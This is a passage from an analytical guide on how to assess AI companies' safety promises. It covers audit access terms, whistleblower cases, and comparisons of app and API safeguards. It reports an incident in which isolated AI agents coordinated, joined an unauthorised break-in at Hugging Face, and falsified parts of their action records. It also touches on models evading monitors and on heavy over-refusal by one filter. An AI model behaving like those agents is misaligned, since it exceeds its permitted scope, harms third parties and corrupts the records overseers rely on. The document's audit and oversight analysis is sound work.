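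Small gaps in the index therefore mean very little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. In a domain graded by four reviewers, if one had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D, its overall score would have risen by about 0.0125, putting it ahead of Z.ai. But the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than 2 points, too large for any plausible disagreement among reviewers to close.

The White House study and the index also rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the same order, except that OpenAI leads in the study and Anthropic leads in the index. The two used different questions and graders, and evidence from different years. But both rely heavily on what companies publish, so they could share the same error.

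### The objection that promising more means more to break

Suppose company A makes 20 demanding promises and keeps 16, while company B makes four easy ones and keeps them all. An assessor who grades each company against its own promises gives A 80% and B 100%, which would encourage other companies to make fewer and easier promises.

Asking every company the same questions avoids most of this problem. If both companies were scored on A's 20 promises, A would still get 80%, but B would get only 20%, assuming its four promises were among the 20 and it did none of the other things on the list. Wang and colleagues could use a common list because the companies they studied had signed nearly the same text. In the index, the five companies with a published safety framework all got a D or better on safety frameworks, while the four without one got a D- or an F. Making promises helped even xAI's grade,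 though the reviewers considered its thresholds effectively non-binding.

But scoring against a common list no longer measures whether companies keep their promises, because B gets 20% without having broken one. It is better to report both how much of the list a company has promised and how much of that it has kept. A then gets 100% and 80%, and B gets 20% and 100%.

Companies that promise more can still get worse publicity. Coverage of the index focused on the four companies that had weakened their pause pledges. DeepSeek couldn't be criticized for this because it had never written a framework. Some of this criticism is deserved, but if only companies that make promises face it, the safest policy is to make none. The institute partly corrects for this by telling each of the four companies without a framework to publish one.

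A company can also raise its score by dropping promises it is breaking. If Company A deletes the four promises it was breaking, it will have kept 16 out of 16, and its compliance score will rise from 80% to 100% without any change in its conduct. An assessor can prevent this by scoring each company against the previous version of its promises as well as the current one.

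## Evidence from reviewers and staff inside the companies

Outside reviewers with access to non-public material and the company's own staff can fill some of the blanks in a scorecard. But the company usually decides what reviewers see and how much they may publish, and it can fire its staff. An assessor therefore has to read the terms of a review as closely as its findings.

### Choosing a reviewer and what to show them

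*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the choices for a company that lets an outsider check whether it follows its own framework. What the reviewer can establish depends largely on what the company lets them see. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could determine whether it specified a Critical standard for GPT-6 Astra. A reviewer would learn from organization charts who had the authority to set that standard, and from internal reports whether and when OpenAI wrote one down. Staff interviews would show whether people worked to it, and access to code and monitoring systems would show whether the controls were running. A reviewer who saw only the charts might not learn whether OpenAI had complied.

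No type of reviewer is good at everything. Homewood and colleagues rate the four biggest accounting firms high on experience with compliance reviews and low on knowledge of advanced AI. They rate evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round, and suggest that a company could hire one of each. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and other groups in the field, so they have some stake in which reviewers companies choose.

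In the cheapest option in the paper, an accounting firm would look at how the company intends to govern itself, and the company would then announce only that a review had taken place. The public would learn almost nothing, because a company that failed the review could truthfully make the same announcement. In the most thorough option, the reviewers would use every kind of source, and the company would publish a summary of their report and delay certain actions until it complied in key areas.

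In a voluntary review, the company normally picks the reviewer and often pays them. An auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, and a stronger one if they also sell that client consulting or model testing. But auditors also have a reputation to protect, because companies look for auditors whom other people trust.

Giving a reviewer access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by logging every file the reviewer opens or keeping documents in a supervised room. Access does not help with vague promises, so the paper suggests requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definitions.

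In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits (Fortune, 2026). Employees of AI companies provided part of its $7.5 million in funding, according to The Decoder, a news site. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a company's safety and security claims and evaluating its practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information.

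AVERI grades audits by how much assurance they give, from limited to very high, and higher grades require more access, as a chart in *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* shows. An assessor can use the same idea informally by asking what a reviewer would have needed to see to justify each finding. AVERI also wants auditors to examine whole companies instead of single models, as Brundage argues in a *Scaling Laws* interview (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). A review of one model gives little evidence about how the company will handle the next one, or about models it uses only internally.

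### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concludes that there is a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed the report's section on this risk using non-public material from Anthropic.

METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary of the results, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a halfway stage, in which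 AI greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it, that could contribute to the same danger.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, but "would likely disagree" based on the report alone. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

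In this review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence didn't adequately show Anthropic knew how dangerous the model was. Anthropic could accurately report only the agreement about risk, and a critic could accurately report only the criticism of the evidence.

The second question matters more for judging a company's commitments. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to justify its decisions to go ahead. Anthropic complied by publishing the report, but METR accepted the conclusion partly because of evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic may have had better evidence that it left out, but in that case the report failed to justify the decision.

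A weak survey method can give the right answer while the risk is low, but if Anthropic used the same kind of survey for a much stronger model, it could get the same reassuring result when the risk was no longer low. The absence of public reports would not help much, since they would come only after a model had automated a field. METR therefore recommended bigger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

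The miscounted answer is a small error, but it shows the value of access, because an outsider who saw only the published summary probably could not have found it. The error also favored Anthropic's conclusion if, as seems likely, a negative answer meant that the model could not do the work. One answer counts for more in a small sample.

METR published two versions of its review. The first covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it, and the second takes account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommends the first. An assessor should also prefer it, because a corrected report shows how the company responds to criticism but not how well it reasoned without help.

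METR's point about the halfway stage soon became more pressing. In November, METR published a report about Anthropic using AI to significantly speed up model development, which alarmed some people in the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Who controls what a reviewer publishes

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then released a public report in May.

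METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have withdrawn without the public knowing, any time before it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. The option to withdraw also biases the report toward favorable findings, because a company that disliked its private report could have dropped out.

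METR is unusually frank that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the terms of its assessment and some of its judgments. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these admissions make them easier to trust. But because of these choices, a lack of criticism of a company in METR's report doesn't show that the company did well.

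A reviewer's terms can change from one job to the next. In June, a month after the report came out, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR disclosed this at the top of the evaluation. Anyone citing METR's findings on OpenAI should check which terms applied.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

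In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents behaved. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers.

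The investigation also showed how three safeguards worked in practice. Isolation failed on a large scale. The agents' own restraint was not a reliable second barrier, because agents joined the attack even after recognizing that it was outside their assigned task. The records people would use to check on the agents were not fully reliable either, since agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records METR evaluated, though only in small ways. Even if OpenAI had described all three safeguards accurately in a system card, readers would not have known how well the safeguards would work when agents acted together.

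METR's data was missing a small share of the relevant activity. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. METR describes those agents as often unreliable, so the approximate figures deserve some caution.

OpenAI also set the scope of METR's review, excluding earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's investigation process and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and was not asked to confirm it. METR's report is therefore evidence of what the agents did in those days in July, but it doesn't support OpenAI's account of its response or show that the repairs work. It also doesn't settle the claims in California's lawsuit or whether OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, which the company decided to rewrite after the incident.

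OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

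The follow-up to METR's first reports to OpenAI was one part of the process that worked well. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but after METR raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, the company invited the team back twice and supplied more complete records. Stating precisely what is missing helps a cooperative company provide it and makes it harder for an uncooperative one to claim that it provided everything.

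The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of misbehavior. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators would have to work inside the company, because the problem behind the Hugging Face incident arose too early in development for outside tests of a finished model to have caught it. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge.

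GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that embedded assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear way to escalate disagreements. OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors the same month. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

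On November 16, OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will first look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

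The pilots cover important topics, but none is a compliance review, so they probably won't reveal when OpenAI specified its Critical security standard. METR also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring again, which could help show whether the safeguards are robust to a model that can evade some monitors, another question left open by Astra's release.

The assessors' rights to publish differ from those in earlier reviews. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (Transluce) details Transluce's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's.

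| Work | What OpenAI or the other companies control | What the reviewer can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Release of their non-public information; the option to leave silently | Removals that METR considers highly relevant to its conclusions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Approval of the whole text | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Scope; removal of any non-public information | The scope and main terms, and whether important information is missing |
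| Transluce pilot | Access; removal of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |
| Apollo pilot | Removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | How removals affect the conclusions, and any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what staff said |

The last column matters because a reviewer has some leverage if it can publicly report a company's refusals. If Transluce reports that OpenAI declined to show it a particular test, readers learn that the test was withheld, even though they can't see it. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will be able to act on information that the public cannot see.

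The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal model, and risks from internal use were a main reason for embedding evaluators. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but delaying publication would protect most of it.

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods. In Transluce's pilot, OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for conflicts. Screening protects OpenAI from risks such as an assessor with ties to a rival, but the public has more reason to worry about assessors who depend on OpenAI. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, which eases that worry. Goodfire's independence is more of a concern. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion,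 though Goodfire turned the idea down. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

The pilots do not yet give the access that Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has also complained its access is too narrow. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training."

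OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. As of early December 2026, it is fair to say that Altman's pledge has not been met. The pilots are still a gain, and Mowshowitz welcomes them even though he calls them a retreat from the pledge.

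### What staff can add

Employees can tell an assessor about problems that no reviewer thought to ask about. Holden Karnofsky, for example, described pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, which a system card would be very unlikely to mention. But an employee may have seen only part of a decision, or may be biased by a grievance or a large shareholding. Testimony is most useful when the employee saw the events directly and cites a document or date that someone else can check.

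Staff need protection to report safety problems. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law. This covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

OpenAI bans retaliation in its Raising Concerns Policy, recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies, and has run an anonymous hotline since 2024. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. AIWI, which campaigns for companies to publish such policies, had given OpenAI feedback on the previous version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice. It also assessed only the policy's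 wording, not how OpenAI treats people who use it.

Employees who talk to an outside evaluator have less certain protection, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. This became important in October 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the first reports, on October 1, said that the company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

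OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what they had done.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

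Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because their work was inconvenient. Outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers broke a rule without seeing the policy and the material they shared, so the reason for the dismissals remains disputed.

Whoever is right, the researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation among the main reasons why employees withhold information from reviewers. The rules for embedded assessors may add to that fear. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a complaint about the company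 may not want it to know about the request. Until it is clear that staff can speak to assessors safely, a lack of complaints from inside OpenAI is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The most useful further evidence would be how OpenAI has treated other employees in similar cases. Several must have shared sensitive material with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, because OpenAI had asked METR to examine it. If some of them handled that material in much the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain how these three cases differed.

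## Comparing safeguards across a company's products

Anyone can open an account and test the products an AI company sells, while reviewers and staff depend on the company for access. A company often offers the same model in several ways, and safeguards on one may be missing from another. The public uses an app or website, and other businesses build products on the API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. The company may also sell a paid tier, publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and let its own staff use a model before release.

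### Finding out what the policy covers

A company can treat two products differently without breaking a promise, so the first step is to find out which products the promise covers. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) points out that safety frameworks mostly leave out everyday harms such as bullying and self-harm. If a company's app refuses a self-harm question that its API answers, the company has probably not broken its framework, but it may have broken its usage policy if that policy covers both products.

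Usage policies often don't make clear whether safeguards differ between a company's products. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual Standards* that Google's and OpenAI's policies list prohibited content but don't mention any difference between the web version and the API. Companies are sometimes clearer when asked. In an older article, Proof News reported that Anthropic and Meta had said their chatbots' election safeguards were not in their APIs. Google replied that it built guardrails into both its chatbot and its API.

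Asking a chatbot about its rules is an unreliable way to learn how it will behave. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models for their rules on 45 categories of sensitive request, then tested whether they followed them, making 47,496 observations. A model that always followed its stated rules would score 1. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.80, excluding 13 categories for which it gave no usable rule. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.55, DeepSeek-V3.1 0.29 and Meta's Llama 3.3 0.25. In most of the mismatches, the model's stated rule was to always refuse, but it complied.

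These are older models, and some of the mismatches are harmless. Under its stated rules, DeepSeek's model would never help promote a religion, but it complied with all ten requests to do so, including one for a Facebook post in favour of Hinduism. DeepSeek's model also classified the stated rules, including its own, although GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its classifications. The low scores don't show that any company broke its policy, because the rules were the models' own descriptions. But they do make a screenshot of a chatbot explaining its rules weak evidence of what the company promised or how the product behaves.

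### Sending matched requests

Once the assessor knows what the policy covers, the next step is to send identically worded requests to each product and compare the answers. Each request should start a new conversation, with memory and web search off where possible. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) also sent each request to the app and the API within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to happen in between.

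They used this method mainly on ordinary test questions, in seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the app answers. An app and an API can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to safety, so the assessor should also test harmless requests. If the app refuses more of those too, it may be more cautious in general rather than better at recognising danger.

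Here is an invented example. An assessor sends 500 requests that a company's policy forbids to both its app and its API, with these results:

| | API refuses | API answers |
|---|---|---|
| App refuses | 150 | 60 |
| App answers | 15 | 275 |

The app refuses 210 of the 500 requests (42%) and the API refuses 165 (33%), a gap of 9 percentage points. The requests on which they differ give the same gap, since only the app refuses 60 of them and only the API refuses 15, and (60 − 15) / 500 = 9%.

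To see whether chance could explain the gap, the assessor looks only at those 75 pairs, because the other 425 favour neither product. If the two products were equally strict, each of the 75 would be like a coin toss, and about 37 or 38 would fall on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

(60 − 15)² / (60 + 15) = 2025 / 75 = 27

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance about one time in 20, and a result of 27 or more less than one time in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5.7 to 12.3 percentage points. If the split had been 38 to 37, the products would still have disagreed on 75 requests, but they would have been about equally strict overall.

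The test assumes that the 500 requests are independent. If they were 50 questions sent ten times each, a few unusual questions could produce most of the gap. The test also can't show why the products differ.

### ChatGPT and Gemini on the web and through the API

Lipphardt and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini by both routes during one week in October 2025. The statements covered topics including religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality, violence and drugs. Judges decided which answer in each pair was more "moderated", which could mean a refusal or just more caution. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge thought one route's answer was stricter.

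| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human annotators, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently stricter than the API versions. All three judges lean toward that conclusion, but the difference is statistically significant under McNemar's test only with Claude's judgments. GPT-4o's counts give test statistics of 3.0 for Gemini and 0.8 for ChatGPT, both below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84, and the human annotators found too few differences for a conclusive test. Claude agreed with the humans on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier, which rated each answer alone, marked more of Gemini's API answers as moderated (89%) than its web answers (78%).

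The researchers also collected only one answer per statement from each product, so they couldn't measure how much the answers vary by chance. They acknowledge that they had no harmless statements for comparison. But they published all 400 answers, so others can judge them again.

A stricter answer isn't always safer. For example, one of the statements was a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square, and refusing to answer it protects nobody. Lipphardt and colleagues mainly worry that ordinary users get less information than developers, whereas the usual worry is that API safeguards are too weak.

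### The Online Harms AI Audit

Steel and colleagues tested four consumer chatbots in May and June 2026 against six kinds of harm named in a Canadian bill. One AI model played a determined user in English and French, and another judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. The chatbots fully complied in 145 of 420 conversations (35%). Each percentage below comes from 60 conversations, and the percentage for Claude's app combines its separate English and French results.

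| Product | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, app | Model in the API | Model in the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash Lite (40%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | – | Not visible |

ChatGPT's app looks much safer than its API, but the app was running different models, as the last two columns show, and this is the main confounder. The app's lower rate could come from extra safeguards, the smaller model, or both, and Steel and colleagues say they can't separate these. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-mini through the API, an assessor could test it there. A rate near 38% would suggest that the model explains most of the gap, and a rate near 62% would point to the app's safeguards.

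Claude's comparison is the cleanest because both routes used the same model, but it rests on a difference between one harmful answer and four. Gemini's two routes differ by only three conversations. The researchers also reached all the APIs through OpenRouter, a broker that may not behave exactly like the companies' own connections.

The confounder matters less to users, because OpenAI chooses which model its app runs and anyone using the free app gets the lower rate whatever the cause. The confounder does matter to an assessor who wants to credit OpenAI with adding a safeguard, or to predict what will happen when the app switches models.

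Meta AI's low rate of harmful answers also needs careful interpretation. Its filter blocked 87% of the conversations, often at a harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. The audit counted harmful answers but not needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

### Random variation and updates

Chatbots often give different answers to the same request. The audit repeated each test up to three times, and in 27% of cases the chatbot complied in some runs but not in others. The figure was 50% for Gemini and 35% for ChatGPT. Some of this variation came from the AI playing the user, which wrote new messages each time. Still, a pair of screenshots showing that the app refused and the API complied is weak evidence that their safeguards differ. The assessor should repeat each request on both the app and the API and check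 how often each one's results vary.

Model updates can also create a false gap between products. Google released a new Gemini model during the audit, so Steel and colleagues reran the whole API test. The overall rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 58% to 62%, but they fell from 10 of 12 conversations to 4 of 12 on self-harm and rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6 on cyberbullying. An assessor who had tested the API before the release and the app after it could have mistaken these changes for a difference between products. Companies can also update an app without notice, or update only one mode. Google updated its Deep Think mode without publishing a separate evaluation, for example. Assessors can look for such changes by recording the date and displayed model name for every answer and repeating some early requests at the end.

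A safety gap between a company's app and its API may reverse from one model to the next. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 was slightly worse in the app. Voice is another route to check. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) found that none of four models produced a protective response called "safety confirmation" in thirty answers through the API, but each did so in at least one app or voice setting.

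### A larger test

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, dealt with random variation by sending each of 30 questions 100 times to the apps and APIs of five companies. That gave them 30,000 answers. The APIs answered directly 77.4% of the time and the apps 62.2%. A direct answer can be good, since some of the questions asked for help with suicidal thoughts. The more worrying results come from the six questions that clinicians had rated as very high risk:

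| Model | Direct answers to very-high-risk questions, API | Direct answers to very-high-risk questions, app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 48.2% | 0% |
| Grok | 43.0% | 2.7% |
| Llama | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemini | 15.8% | 14.3% |
| ChatGPT | 0.2% | 5.8% |

Claude's app refused or deflected every time, while its API answered almost half the time. ChatGPT's app answered more often than its API, but anyone who read only the combined figures (24.8% for the APIs and 4.6% for the apps) would assume the opposite. The evidence is also narrower than the number of answers suggests, because all the direct API answers in this group came from three of the six questions.

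Again, the cause is hard to identify. Cantor and colleagues note that Anthropic and xAI publish their apps' system prompts (standing instructions that the company adds to conversations), but Meta and OpenAI do not. Even publishing the prompts might not reveal the cause, because the accuracy gap hardly changed when Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulated versions of them to API requests.

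Companies may object that test questions are artificial. Google complained of "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" after Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, called the AI features in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). Asking both products the same questions partly answers this objection, because any oddness in the questions applies to both. But a difference in how the products answer rare questions doesn't show how many users it affects.

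### Which differences are justified

A company can protect its products differently and still be consistent, as long as it treats cases with the same risk alike. An API, for example, is partly meant to let customers fit safeguards to their own work. A difference in safeguards is justified if it reflects a difference in risk, and the company can publish evidence that it does.

| Reason for the difference | What has to be true | What the company could publish |
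|---|---|---|
| The users are professionals | The company checks who they are | How many applicants it checked and refused, and how many accounts it later suspended |
| Customers add their own safeguards | Most customers do, and the safeguards work | Test results from a sample of customers' products |
| Some users are children | The company can tell children from adults | How often its age check is wrong, in each direction |

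Having an API account doesn't make someone a professional. The claim that API users are professionals also doesn't explain why Gemini's app did no better than its API in the audit. OpenAI had a better basis for treating users differently when it first limited GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

A company's terms may make customers responsible for adding safeguards, as Anthropic's did when Proof News examined them, but this doesn't show that customers have added any. A game for teenagers could use the API with no added safeguards and no plan for a player who mentions suicide. Companies could copy the design of *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which ran simulated conversations with 18 chatbot APIs, with and without an added instruction that the user was 13 to 17 and needed extra protection. If the instruction worked well, a company could reasonably leave customers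 to add it, as long as it told them to and checked that they did.

Stricter rules for children are easy to defend but hard to apply. None of the four companies in the audit verified age at sign-up. OpenAI estimates age from behaviour and account details, and Meta also tries to infer it, but neither has published its error rate.

Differences between free and paid tiers are harder to justify, because paying doesn't make a person less vulnerable. A company might reasonably use fewer safeguards on a free tier whose model is too weak to help with a serious attack, but that reasoning doesn't apply to self-harm safeguards. The audit used only free accounts, and Wang, Baumann and colleagues used one paid plan per company, so neither study compares tiers. An assessor who compares them will face the same confounder, because paid tiers often use a different model.

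### Open weights and internal use

Once a company has published a model's weights, people can run the model without the app's filters and retrain it to refuse less, so an assessor shouldn't expect the download to be as well protected as the app. The assessor should check whether the company, before deciding to publish, tested the model without those filters and after someone had tried to remove its refusals. These tests matter for models like Llama 4, whose weights are public. Cantor and colleagues got a direct answer to one very-high-risk question all 100 times through an API, compared with once in Meta's app. A downloaded model is at least easy to test, because the file doesn't change.

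Internal use is the hardest to compare, because outsiders can't send requests to a company's staff tools. It may get weaker checks than a public release. Staff can start using a model before the release tests are finished, and they may need a version with fewer refusals for research. For example, the misalignment safeguards in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex apply to internal use only when it is "large-scale". Employees are easier to identify than customers, which justifies somewhat looser safeguards. But knowing who the users are doesn't protect against a model that causes harm on its own initiative, and inside the company the model may have access to valuable code and computers.

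An assessor can ask the company when internal use began, which tests it ran beforehand, how many people and agents use the model, and whether its monitors can stop an action or only record it. A reviewer with access could also give the staff and customer versions the same tasks, then compare what each version did and how much of it the monitors caught.

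## Comparing decisions across kinds of risk

A company can be equally careful with all its products and still protect people much better against one kind of harm than another. For example, it might test whether every model can help with biological weapons but hardly check how its chatbot affects depressed teenagers. An assessor can check whether the company applies one standard by asking the same five questions about each risk: how severe the harm could be, how likely the company thinks it is, what evidence the company requires, what safeguard it then needs, and who decides.

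This table gives the answers for OpenAI, mainly from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence required | Safeguard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Estimated, but neither framework gives a figure | Tests before release, with deeper expert tests if needed | Strong security and misuse protection at High; halt at Critical until standards exist | Safety Advisory Group recommends, leadership decides |
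| Cyber | As above | As above | As above | As above, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | As above |
| Loss of control | As above for AI that speeds up AI research; other forms still under study | As above | Tests for AI research ability; mostly "exploratory" tiers for the rest | Strong security at High and a halt at Critical for AI research; a misalignment safeguards report for long-range autonomy | As above |
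| Manipulation | Outside the first framework, inside the second | No estimate yet | No tiers to test against | Ban on political manipulation; monitoring after release | No separate decision described |
| Child safety | Outside both | Not covered | Not covered | Age estimation and protections for teenagers | Not stated in either |
| Military use | Outside both | Not covered | Not covered | Usage policy and contract terms | Not stated in either |

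A company may be working on a risk even if the cell for it is empty. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers from October 2026, so the company is doing something about child safety. But neither framework sets a level of harm to children at which OpenAI must hold a model back.

The next step is to find rows that differ and check whether the company has given a reason. OpenAI sets thresholds for biology but studies nuclear weapons only as a "Research Category", without thresholds. It explains that much of the relevant information is classified, so nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. That is a good reason for weaker tests but not for weaker safeguards, and OpenAI says it will strengthen its nuclear safeguards in consultation with the US government.

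The assessor should also check whether a company applies its stated reasons consistently across kinds of risk. For example, if it exempts one risk because the science is immature, it should treat other risks with immature science the same way.

### Persuasion in OpenAI's two frameworks

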